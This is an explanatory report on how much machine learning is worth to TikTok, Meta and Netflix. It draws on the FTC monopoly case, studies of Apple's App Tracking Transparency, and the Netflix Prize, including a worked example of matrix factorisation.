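TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. Users spent over 70 percent of their time in the app on the For You page. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent and on Instagram by 4 to 5 percent. Those estimates included many people who had not yet installed TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, Meta estimated a reduction of 17 to 26 percent.

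### What else helped TikTok

An acquisition and heavy advertising also helped TikTok grow. ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok the following year, which gave TikTok an existing audience and supply of videos. ByteDance also reportedly spent about $1 billion on advertising in 2018, and a start-up with the same algorithm but no money might have remained unknown.

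Advertising can persuade people to install an app, but it does not explain why they keep opening it. In leaked remarks to employees in 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that TikTok did not retain users especially well once it stopped advertising to them. If he was right, advertising alone probably does not explain TikTok's later growth.

Short videos and easy editing tools made it simple for amateurs to contribute. Short videos also suited the recommender, because someone who watches twenty clips gives it twenty reactions to learn from in the time one long video takes. But neither the format nor the tools were new. Vine, which Twitter owned, had offered six-second videos since 2013, mainly from accounts that people chose to follow, and Twitter closed it in 2017. Facebook launched its own short-video app, Lasso, in 2018 and shut it two years later. These closures show that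 the format was not enough for success, although both apps had other weaknesses, so they can't show how TikTok would have done without its recommender.

Facebook's network of friends was also losing some of its value. The court describes several changes that had little to do with TikTok:

- The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 91 percent in 2024, and many people began keeping up with friends in group chats instead of public posts.
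- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere.
- Friend lists went stale, filling up with people whom users had known years earlier and no longer cared to hear from.

Only about one in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post in the main feed on a given day. An internal Instagram presentation attributed the shrinking share of friends' posts in the feed to a shortage of those posts rather than to the ranking algorithm. TikTok therefore competed with a friend network that had fewer and fewer friends' posts to show.

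Of these causes, Musical.ly and the advertising best explain how TikTok found its first American users, and the recommender best explains why so many stayed without their friends. TikTok has had much less success adding a friend network. Users spend only about 1 percent of their time in its tab for friends' videos, and fewer than 10 percent import their phone contacts. TikTok grew despite Facebook's network effect but didn't reproduce it, so people who wanted to see their friends' holiday photos still had reason to use Facebook or Instagram, though they spent less of their day doing so.

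### How Meta answered with Reels

Meta added Reels, a feed of short recommended videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It had to train and run a large recommendation model, rebuild its video player and give creators video-making tools. Reels cost about $4 billion in 2024, roughly 2.5 percent of Meta's advertising revenue that year. It also carried fewer ads than the older feeds. TikTok estimated internally that the change would cost Meta 6 percent of its ad revenue in 2022.

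Meta measured the effect of Reels by withholding it from a control group of Instagram users. People with Reels spent 48 percent more time in the app and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent by close to that amount.

People with Reels spend 148 minutes on Instagram for every 100 spent by people without it, so Reels accounts for about a third of the first group's time. That figure overstates what better ranking added to Reels, because it also includes the effect of the format and the videos themselves, and a cruder recommender would have kept some of the gain. Kuaishou's new model added only about 1 percent when measured against an already good recommender.

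Meta also tried showing some Facebook users 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less. Time in the app barely changed in either group. This suggests that a recommender can replace some friends' posts without driving people away, though Meta did not test removing them all.

By January 2025, Americans spent 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' content. Those shares had fallen over the previous two years by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram. Americans spent most of their Instagram time watching Reels. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

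Meta rebuilt Instagram in less than five years around the kind of feed that had threatened it. Better ranking helped TikTok enter the market, but it did not stop a rich competitor with billions of users from offering a similar feed.

### The monopoly case

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, claiming that the company had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (*FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, a 2025 summary by the law firm Skadden).

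In antitrust law, a firm has monopoly power if it can profitably charge well above the competitive price. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent question was whether Meta could make them noticeably worse, for example by adding more ads, without losing too much of users' time. That depended on which other apps people would use instead.

The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in a market for keeping up with friends and family. Judge Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which left Meta with about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market. He considered YouTube's inclusion more debatable, but concluded that adding TikTok alone defeated the FTC's claim. With TikTok included but not YouTube, Meta's share was 54 percent by the FTC expert's measure, and Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power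 in a firm with less than 75 percent.

The ruling concerns Meta's position in 2025. Boasberg accepted that friend-sharing apps might have been a separate market when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and even when the FTC sued. His decision therefore does not contradict the usual account of Facebook's rise.

### What people do when an app disappears

Much of the evidence came from times when one of the apps suddenly became unavailable. TikTok became unavailable in the United States in January 2025, just before a law was due to ban it unless ByteDance sold its US business.

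| App that became unavailable | When | What happened to other apps |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2018, for 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| TikTok in India | 2020, by government ban | After nine months, time had risen over 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram |
| Facebook and Instagram | October 2021, for several hours | TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
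| TikTok in the United States | January 2025, for about half a day | Time rose 58% or 72% on Instagram and 10% or 12% on Facebook, depending on the measure |

India's TikTok ban is the most informative case because it lasted. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use had followed a similar pattern before the ban. Over the nine months studied, time on Facebook did not change in the comparison group. Time on Instagram rose by about 25 percent in the comparison group and about 150 percent in India, so Indians spent about twice as much time on Instagram as the comparison would predict (2.5 ÷ 1.25). Some of that increase may have come from Reels, which Instagram introduced in India shortly after the ban.

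List also ran an experiment with 6,000 people. He paid some of them $4 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut that use by about two thirds. To see which apps they particularly favoured as replacements, he calculated:

replacement ratio = app's share of the freed time ÷ app's share of earlier phone time

When people cut back on Instagram, TikTok received 2.7 times as much of the freed time as its earlier share would predict. The ratio was 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. A ratio of 1 would mean that people had spread the extra time over their usual apps in proportion to their earlier use.

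These results are good evidence that the apps compete for spare minutes, but weaker evidence about friend networks. When Instagram goes down for an afternoon, a user can watch TikTok instead but cannot move 200 friends to another service that quickly. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports stronger antitrust enforcement, objects in a brief to how heavily the court relied on such shifts in how users spend their time.

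### The FTC's reply and the appeal

The FTC argues that Reels competes with TikTok, but that TikTok is no substitute for sharing with friends on Meta's apps. It compares Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food. The supermarket now competes with pet shops, but people still can't buy their weekly groceries at a pet shop, however popular the supermarket's pet food becomes. Americans still view over a billion friends-and-family posts a day on Meta's apps, and almost nobody uses those apps only for Reels.

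Boasberg replied that people had been leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Reels existed, so strangers' videos must have been replacing friends' posts. In Meta's own test, people with Reels also spent less time on Instagram's main feed. This shows that Reels and the feed compete for time, but not that they meet the same need, just as someone might watch television instead of phoning a friend without finding the two interchangeable.

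The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) raises a different objection, based on the Cellophane fallacy. In 1956 the Supreme Court decided that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers would switch to other wrapping if the price rose. Critics pointed out that du Pont was probably already charging a monopoly price. Any monopolist raises its price until a further increase would drive away too many customers, so their readiness to leave does not prove that competition is working. By the same reasoning, Meta might already be showing as many ads as users will tolerate.

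Both sides cite the same experiment, in which Facebook users who saw no ads spent 7 percent more time in the app. Boasberg took the small effect as a sign that ads had not distorted people's choice between Facebook and TikTok. The economists think the small effect is consistent with monopoly, because it means Meta can show many ads without users spending much less time in the app. The experiment alone cannot establish which interpretation is right, because it does not measure how many ads Meta would show if it had stronger rivals for friend sharing.

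The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, the agency argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The District of Columbia and 28 states support the agency on this point (MLex, *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC*, 2026). In its answer, Meta stresses how few of the posts in its feeds now come from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

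### How much each firm owes to machine learning

TikTok's position in the United States probably rests mostly on machine learning. Its users spend most of their time in a feed that could not work without a recommender, and its attempts to build a friend network have added little. The recommender's first audience came from ByteDance's spending and its acquisition of Musical.ly. But now that Instagram and YouTube offer similar feeds, TikTok's lead in ranking probably protects it less than it did in 2020, and its creators and its users' habits matter more.

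Meta's early dominance owed much less to machine learning. Friends brought people to Facebook and kept them there, and the company bought two of the apps most likely to draw them away. Today Meta relies heavily on recommendation to hold people's attention, as the Reels test shows, and its income also depends on ad prediction. But Meta could show Reels to people who already had its apps, and it could afford to earn less from Reels while improving it. A start-up with an equally good recommender would have had to attract users first.

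## What Apple's tracking limits showed about the value of ad targeting

Most purchases that follow a Meta ad happen in other companies' apps or on their websites, so Meta depends on outside data to learn which ads lead to sales. In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and sites. This made the data much harder to get from iPhones. Because Meta kept its models but lost some of their data, the change gave researchers a natural experiment on the data's value.

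### How an iPhone linked an ad to a sale

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that is the same in every app on the phone. Suppose a woman taps an ad for running shoes on Instagram and then buys a pair in the Nike app. Before ATT, Meta learned about the sale in three steps:

1. Instagram recorded her phone's identifier when she tapped the ad.
2. The Nike app read the same identifier and sent it to Meta with a record of the purchase.
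3. Meta matched the two codes, credited the ad with the sale and used the result as training data.

The identifier also helped Meta choose ads for her, because other apps could report what she did in them.

Since iOS 14.5, an app can read a device's advertising identifier only if the user agrees to let it "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". Apple's rules also forbid some other ways of tracking users who refuse, according to *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). The ad network may still receive a limited report with the campaign's number and a code for what the customer did (*Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games*, 2021). Meta can then learn that a campaign produced a sale, but not who the buyer was.

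Only 11 to 15 percent of users agreed to tracking soon after the launch, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Adjust, a company that measures mobile advertising, found that the average had risen to 38 percent by early 2026. The share of sales Meta can match is lower, because the shopper has to agree in both Instagram and the Nike app. If the two choices were independent, only 14 percent of people would agree in both (0.38 × 0.38). The true share is probably higher, since someone who agrees in one app is more likely to agree in another.

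### Fewer clicks and lower sales

Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, used two datasets to study how Apple's tracking limits affected advertisers. An anonymous analytics company supplied weekly records of advertisers' spending and results on Meta, Google and TikTok. Grips Intelligence, where one of the researchers worked, supplied online retailers' revenue by device and by the source of each visit. The final samples contained 1,221 advertisers and 773 retailers, according to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025).

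The researchers could not simply count the sales that Meta reported. The recorded cost of a conversion rose by about 50 percent after ATT, but some of that increase came from sales that still happened and that Meta could no longer see. They therefore used click-through rate (CTR), which Meta measures in its own apps and which ATT left intact. Within each advertiser's account, they compared ads aimed at purchases with ads aimed at clicks:

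effect of ATT = change in CTR of purchase ads − change in CTR of click ads

The click-through rate of purchase ads fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to that of click ads. That is a 37 percent fall from the starting rate of 1.4 percent, so an ad that used to get 14 clicks per thousand showings would get about 9. The two kinds of ad had followed similar trends before ATT, which makes another cause less likely. The result shows that the ads reached less interested people, but purchases may not have fallen by the same percentage.

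Advertisers moved some of their money to Google. Before ATT, the average advertiser in the sample gave Meta 73 percent of its combined spending on Meta, Google and TikTok. Among advertisers above that average, Google's share rose by 4.8 percentage points and Meta's fell by 4.4 points relative to the other advertisers, while TikTok's did not rise. The 4.4-point fall applies only to these more Meta-dependent firms in the sample, although UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* presents it as a fall in Meta's share of the whole online ad market.

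To measure the effect on sales, Aridor and colleagues split the retailers at the median by the share of their revenue that came from visits that began on Facebook or Instagram. They followed both halves from a year before ATT to 18 months after it. Revenue at the more dependent retailers was about 37 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. (The draft's text gives the figure as 39 percent, but its main estimate, a change of −0.463 in the logarithm of revenue, works out to 37.) Splitting the retailers by their share of revenue from Apple devices gave a similar gap, about 41 percent.

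The losses came mainly from a drop in orders from new customers. In a smaller sample of 222 firms, the more dependent firms received 28.5 percent fewer orders from new customers, with no clear change in orders from existing customers. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024), an earlier version of the research, put that drop at 26.2 percent.

The average loss of 37 percent came entirely from small retailers. Their estimated shortfall was 68 percent, while large retailers had no measurable loss. The average weights all retailers equally, regardless of size, so it does not mean that the group lost 37 percent of its total sales.

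Losses this large are hard to explain, given how little of the retailers' revenue came directly from Meta. In 95 percent of the monthly records, visits from Facebook and Instagram supplied no more than 18 percent of revenue, so losing all those sales would not have cut a typical firm's revenue by 37 percent. The records may understate Meta's contribution, because they count each sale under the last link the customer followed. Someone who saw a shop on Instagram and later searched for it on Google would count as Google's customer. But the retailers that depended more on Meta may also have lost sales for other reasons, such as the end of the pandemic's online shopping boom. When the researchers allowed each category of goods its own trend, the shortfall dropped to about a third. The abstract of the published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, gives a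 range of 8 to 40 percent, depending on the method, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### What Meta's own forecasts predicted

Cecere and Lemaire (2024), in *Have I Seen you Before?*, compared iPhones with Android phones, which ATT did not affect. They used Meta's planning tool, which predicts a campaign's results before the advertiser pays for it. From March to July 2021, they collected predictions of what €100 a day would buy for 1,032 American audiences, such as men aged 18 to 34 who were interested in games, with separate predictions for iPhones and Android phones.

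After ATT, the predicted number of actions per showing fell by 7.5 percent on iPhones relative to Android. For ads meant to get people to install an app, it fell by about 21 percent. For ads meant only to get clicks, it rose by about 1 percent. This fits the results from Aridor and colleagues, who found a 37 percent fall in clicks on ads aimed at purchases. Meta could still see who clicked, so it could still find people likely to click.

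The effect was probably larger than 7.5 percent for people who refused tracking, because many iPhone users in the sample had not yet installed the new software. About 70 percent had installed it by late June, and when Cecere and Lemaire counted only dates from then on as the period after ATT, the fall grew to 10.5 percent. These figures are forecasts from Meta's model, not records of what people did, although advertisers would have had little use for the tool if its forecasts were badly wrong.

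The predicted price of showing an ad on an iPhone also fell by 10 percent relative to Android, though prices on both rose. Some advertisers probably moved their budgets from iPhone users to Android users, and that money stayed with Meta.

### A randomised test of outside data

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, ran an experiment inside Meta for one week in autumn 2021. It covered 70,909 campaigns by advertisers in more than 160 countries. For each campaign, Meta set aside two random groups, each with 5 percent of the audience and 5 percent of the budget. In one group, the system used sales data from outside Meta to find likely buyers. In the other, it showed the same ads to people who were likely to click. Meta also withheld the ads from a random tenth of each group, so the researchers could count the customers that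 the ads had caused:

cost per extra customer = spending ÷ (customers with the ads − customers expected without them)

With the sales data, the median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000 spent, at a cost of $38.16 each. The median loss from switching to clicks was 6.2 customers per $1,000, which would raise the cost per customer by 31 percent, to $49.93. About a tenth of campaigns would have gained more customers by switching, possibly because a system that targets likely buyers tends to reach people who would have bought anyway.

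The paper concludes that small advertisers would suffer more, but this depends on the measure. The median small advertiser would lose 17.6 customers per $1,000, compared with 3.8 for a large one. But small advertisers' ads were much more effective to begin with, so their cost per extra customer would rise less, by 28 percent compared with 39 percent for large advertisers.

This experiment probably understates what outside data are worth. The system that optimized for clicks could still use outside data to describe people, and lost only the ability to optimize for purchases. The test also took place after ATT, when Meta had already lost much of its data from iPhones. However, the click system was simplified and performed slightly worse than Meta's usual version, which would make outside data look more valuable than they are.

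The experiment also assumes that a single advertiser loses the data while its competitors keep theirs. If all of them lost it, each ad space would be worth less to them and they would bid less for it. Advertisers' costs would then rise by less than 31 percent, and Meta would bear part of the loss through lower prices. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time, but the company had no right to block publication on the basis of the results.

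The figure "37 percent" has three different meanings in this research, which are easy to confuse in summaries. The third comes from a 2022 draft of the paper on the Meta experiment, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, which had estimated that the cost of an extra customer rose 37 percent, from $43.88 to $60.19.

| What the 37 percent measures | Compared with | Latest figure |
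|---|---|---|
| Fall in the CTR of Meta ads aimed at purchases | The same advertisers' ads aimed at clicks | 36.6% |
| Shortfall in revenue at Meta-dependent retailers | Retailers that depended less on Meta | 8–40%, depending on method |
| Rise in the cost of an extra customer | The same campaigns with outside sales data | 31% |

The estimate means that the more dependent retailers ended up with 37 percent less revenue than similar, less dependent ones. If a less dependent retailer grew from $100,000 to $110,000 a month, a similar but more dependent one would have ended up at about $69,000. UCLA Anderson Review and the University of Hamburg both describe the shortfall as 37 percent less "revenue growth", which could be misread as growth slowing from 10 percent to 6.3 percent.

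### Meta's $10 billion forecast

In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year. Its revenue in 2021 had been about $118 billion, so the forecast loss was:

$10 billion ÷ $118 billion = 8.5 percent

This is the only company-level figure of its kind, but the calculation is rough, partly because ATT had already reduced revenue for part of 2021. Dividing instead by what Meta's 2022 revenue would have been without ATT, about $127 billion ($117 billion in actual revenue plus the $10 billion loss), gives 7.9 percent. Both percentages also spread the loss over all users, including those on Android. If half of Meta's revenue had come from people with Apple devices, $10 billion would have been about 17 percent of that half.

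The larger difficulty is separating the effect of Apple's limits from Meta's other problems at the time. TikTok was taking users' time, and Meta was moving people to Reels, which carried fewer ads than its older feeds. Rising prices and interest rates made advertisers cautious, and online shopping was slowing after the pandemic. Meta's revenue fell by about 1 percent in 2022, but that total alone doesn't show how much of the weakness came from each cause.

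Meta had an interest in the figure too. It was campaigning against Apple's rule, and a loss caused by Apple was easier to explain to shareholders than one caused by a better competitor. But a public company also has good reason not to exaggerate bad news to investors. Nobody outside Meta can check the number because the company did not publish its calculation. *Goodbye Tracking?* cites another estimate of about $10 billion, from the Financial Times, but that one covered several technology companies together.

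### How Meta recovered

Meta's revenue grew by about 16 percent in 2023 and has kept growing. In the first half of 2026 it took in $117 billion, about as much as in all of 2021. Meta had responded to ATT in several ways.

Meta began to estimate the conversions it could no longer track. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people who allow tracking click on an ad and 50 of them buy something. If 4,000 people who refused tracking also click, Meta might estimate that about 200 of them bought something, after adjusting for differences between the groups. These modelled conversions can give an advertiser a useful total, but they do not show which people bought, and the ad system learned from that information.

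Meta also tried to collect more data of its own. It can record purchases from shops inside Facebook and Instagram, and forms that people fill in through ads there, without Apple's identifier. However, Aridor and colleagues found that advertisers barely changed the share of their Meta budget spent on goals that Meta could record itself, at least until October 2022. Before ATT, nearly 93 percent of campaigns had aimed at actions outside Meta's apps.

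Finally, Meta built the much larger ad models it uses today, which learn more from the records that remain. Meta still needs sales data, because its model of each user predicted worst when it learned from ad views alone.

The retailers' results suggest that these measures did not replace the lost data quickly. Their revenue fell behind over about three months and stayed behind for the rest of the 18 months, although Meta was already using modelled conversions. No comparable study covers the later years, when the larger models arrived. Meta's revenue in those years also gained from ads in Reels, heavy spending by Chinese online retailers and the growing share of iPhone users who agree to tracking.

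Tracking data can still be valuable to a firm that has lost it, even if better prediction fully restores the firm's revenue. Suppose losing the data cuts revenue from $100 to $92, and a better model then raises it by 20 percent, to about $110. The firm has more than recovered, but it might have earned $120 using the same model with the old data.

### What ATT reveals about the algorithm

ATT changed the data and left the algorithm in place, so it answers a different question from how much machine learning is worth to Meta:

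- **Loss from ATT** = revenue with Meta's model and all its data − revenue with the same model and less data
- **Value of a better model** = revenue with Meta's model and all its data − revenue with a simpler model and the same data

The 8.5 percent figure is not an estimate of what Meta's engineers add. Even a simple model needs to know who bought what, so a firm could lose a great deal from ATT with a model no better than its rivals'. A firm with an excellent model could lose very little if the model could infer the missing facts from other behaviour.

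The ATT loss does give a rough minimum for the value of having some form of prediction. Sales data help target ads only if a system uses them to predict who will buy. If Meta did at least as well with less data as it would have done with no prediction, then giving up prediction would have cost it at least as much as the worse targeting did. The rest of the ATT loss came from poorer reports to advertisers, who may have cut their spending because they could no longer see the sales. No published figure separates the two parts of the loss.

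### Apple's control of the phone

Apple could weaken Meta's ad model without building a better one because it controlled the phone's software and the App Store. An app that refused to show the prompt could not stay in the store. Meta had a very good predictor and billions of users, and it objected strongly to the rule, but it still had to comply. Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy point out in *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* that privacy rules made by private firms can harm competition, partly because advertisers have trouble replacing one ad network with another.

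Apple's power over Meta had limits. The rule did not apply to Android phones, and it would have done little damage if most iPhone users had agreed to tracking. Meta also kept its audience and everything it learned from people's behaviour in its own apps.

It is less clear how much Apple gained. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's share of the mobile app advertising market had tripled in six months, according to MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022). The report that Apple commissioned contradicted this, but Apple supplied no internal figures to support it. Google probably gained more from Meta's advertisers than Apple did.

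### The European cases

European competition authorities have objected to how Apple treats its own advertising more than to the idea of asking permission. Apple does not show the ATT prompt for its own ads, because they use data from its own services instead of combining data from different companies. It asks for consent to those ads through a separate prompt with different wording. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a critic who noticed that the refusal button comes first in the prompt for other companies' apps and last in Apple's own.

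France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Its competition authority found that ATT was needlessly complicated and put smaller app publishers at a disadvantage, because European privacy law often required them to ask for consent a second time. According to the University of Hamburg, the authority used the findings of Aridor and colleagues to reject Apple's argument that ATT had not harmed advertisers. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the repeated consent requests.

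Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in February 2025 that Apple might be illegally favouring itself. It closed the case in August 2026 without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Apple agreed to change the prompt for seven years, supervised by an independent trustee. Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and app publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Publishers will also be able to combine Apple's request with the one that privacy law requires.

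Apple must make the changes within four months of receiving the decision, dated 13 August, so they are due around mid-December 2026. PPC Land reports that the commitments cover only users in Germany, while Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries, so Apple may be extending them voluntarily. The authority says it is not trying to raise the number of people who agree, and nobody has yet tested whether the new prompt will raise it.

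As of August, Poland and Romania still had cases open. The German advertising association ZAW (2026), whose members had complained about ATT, says the German decision also gives companies substantial grounds to claim damages from Apple.

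## The Netflix Prize and the value of more accurate recommendations

Evidence from Netflix helps show how much a better algorithm is worth when the data stay the same, a question that Apple's tracking rule left open. Netflix held a public contest to improve its predictions, and its researchers have since estimated what it would lose by going back to an older recommender. For most of its history the company sold only subscriptions, so good recommendations made money by keeping members from cancelling.

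### A million dollars for 10 percent less error

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 titles. Contestants had to predict another 2,817,131 ratings that Netflix kept secret. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how Netflix split these at random into two halves. Scores on the quiz set appeared on a public leaderboard, while scores on the test set decided the winner. This meant that nobody could win by adjusting guesses until their leaderboard score improved.

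The contest measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where n is the number of ratings:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × sum over ratings of (predicted rating − actual rating)² ]

Squaring makes large mistakes count for more. If three predictions miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average miss is 1 star, but the RMSE is 1.22.

Using each film's average rating as the prediction gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set, and Cinematch scored 0.9514, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). One team beat Cinematch within a week. After a year, researchers at AT&T Labs had cut the error by 8.43 percent, but reaching the 10 percent target took nearly two more years and several mergers between rival teams. The winners, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, finished with 0.8567 on the test set, against 0.9525 for Cinematch. Copeland (2009), in *Box office boffo for brainiacs*, reported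 that a second group had the same score but had submitted its entry 24 minutes later.

| Method | RMSE | Change from Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | +10.8% |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural network | 0.8990 | −5.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | −6.3% |
| Those last two combined | 0.88 | −7.5% |
| 2007 blend of 107 algorithms | 0.8712 | −8.4% |
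| Winning blend, 2009 (quiz set) | 0.8554 | −10.1% |

Matrix factorisation alone supplied over 60 percent of the winners' improvement on Cinematch, and adding one more model brought that to about three quarters. The remaining gains may have come slowly partly because people rate inconsistently. Someone might give a film three stars in March and four in June, and no model can predict that noise. Amatriain notes in *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account from inside Netflix, that this inconsistency limits accuracy to a level fairly close to the contest's target.

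The winners reduced the error by less than a tenth of a star. Such a small reduction may still matter, because several films often have nearly equal predicted ratings. Yehuda Koren, one of the winners, argued on the contest's forum that a 1 percent cut in RMSE could noticeably change the top ten films recommended to a user.

### How matrix factorisation works

The ratings form a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each film. It has 8.5 billion cells, and only about 1.2 percent of them contain a rating. Matrix factorisation estimates the rest by giving every customer and every film a short list of numbers. A film's numbers describe how much it has of certain qualities, and a customer's numbers describe how much that person likes those qualities. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, also allow for films that everyone rates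 highly and for customers who are hard to please:

predicted rating = overall average + film's bias + customer's bias + sum over qualities of (film's number × customer's number)

In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical customer named Joe usually gives 0.3 less. That predicts 3.9 stars before the model considers Joe's particular tastes. Suppose *Titanic* scores 0.8 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, while Joe scores −0.5 for romance, which he dislikes, and 0.4 for spectacle. The prediction becomes:

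3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 + (0.8 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 3.7 stars

Nobody has to label films as romantic or spectacular. The computer starts with arbitrary numbers and looks for the ones that minimise:

sum over known ratings of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of the learned numbers)

The second term discourages extreme values, which might fit a customer's few ratings by coincidence but predict the next one badly. The constant λ sets how strongly the term discourages them.

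One common method goes through the ratings one at a time. If Joe gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the prediction was 0.7 too high. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring λ, his number for romance moves from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.7) × 0.8, or about −0.56. His number for spectacle drops from 0.4 to about 0.37. The film's numbers and the biases also shift slightly, and the computer moves on to the next rating. With 50 numbers for each customer and film, the model has about 25 million numbers to learn, far fewer than the 8.5 billion cells it can fill.

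The qualities it found in the Netflix data often made sense to people. The first ran from crude comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic blockbusters. Koren and his teammates improved the predictions by accounting for changes in a film's popularity and a customer's tastes over time. They also used information about which films each customer had chosen to rate, regardless of the rating.

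### Why Netflix did not use the winning blend

Netflix did use some of the early results. It took the two best models, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine, from the 2007 blend, which its makers had spent more than 2,000 hours on. The contestants had built these models for 100 million ratings that never changed, whereas Netflix had more than 5 billion and received new ones constantly. Its engineers adapted both models to handle this and put them into service.

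The final blend was much harder to run because it combined hundreds of models. A model did not have to be very accurate to improve the blend, as long as its mistakes differed from those of the others, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Töscher and colleagues found that methods based on similar films did poorly alone but worked very well in a blend. For some entries they trained 34 copies of a model on 34 computers. The final blend's error was only 2.8 percent lower than that of the two models Netflix had adopted. Netflix tested some of the new methods and concluded, in Amatriain's words, that the gains "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

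Netflix's business also changed when it began streaming in 2007. In a 2012 blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the company explained how streaming changed the task of recommending titles. DVD customers chose carefully because a disc took days to arrive and more than a day to exchange, and Netflix got no feedback while they watched. Streaming members want something to watch now and can abandon it after five minutes, which Netflix can see. Its recommender could therefore learn from what people watched instead of relying on their ratings. Netflix now also considers the time of day, the device and how long someone watched a title.

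Predicting ratings was never quite the same as choosing what to show. Suppose a member would give a long documentary 4.6 stars but has only a 2 percent chance of playing it tonight, and would give a familiar comedy 3.8 stars but has a 10 percent chance of playing it. A model could predict both ratings perfectly, with an RMSE of zero, and still put the documentary first. Amatriain describes a simple remedy that combines the predicted rating with popularity:

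score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from records of what people played, and b is a constant. Popularity is a strong starting point because the average member is most likely to watch what most others are watching.

The choice matters because members typically lose interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). The paper also shows how hard it is to judge a list by eye. One list of titles similar to *House of Cards* looked more relevant, partly because it included the original British series, but a list that gave more weight to popularity did better in an A/B test.

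In 2009, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, estimated that the winning method ought to make recommendations twice as good, Copeland reported. But the winners kept ownership of it and could also license it to Amazon or Apple. The contest had required them to publish their methods, so rivals could copy much of the algorithm, though they lacked Netflix's members and its 5 billion ratings. In 2010, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a privacy lawsuit and concerns from the FTC. Researchers had identified some of the anonymous customers in the first contest's data by matching their ratings with public ones on another site.

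### The billion-dollar estimate

In 2015 Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, wrote that they thought personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year. This is the best-known estimate of what recommendation was worth to Netflix, which had revenue of about $6.8 billion that year.

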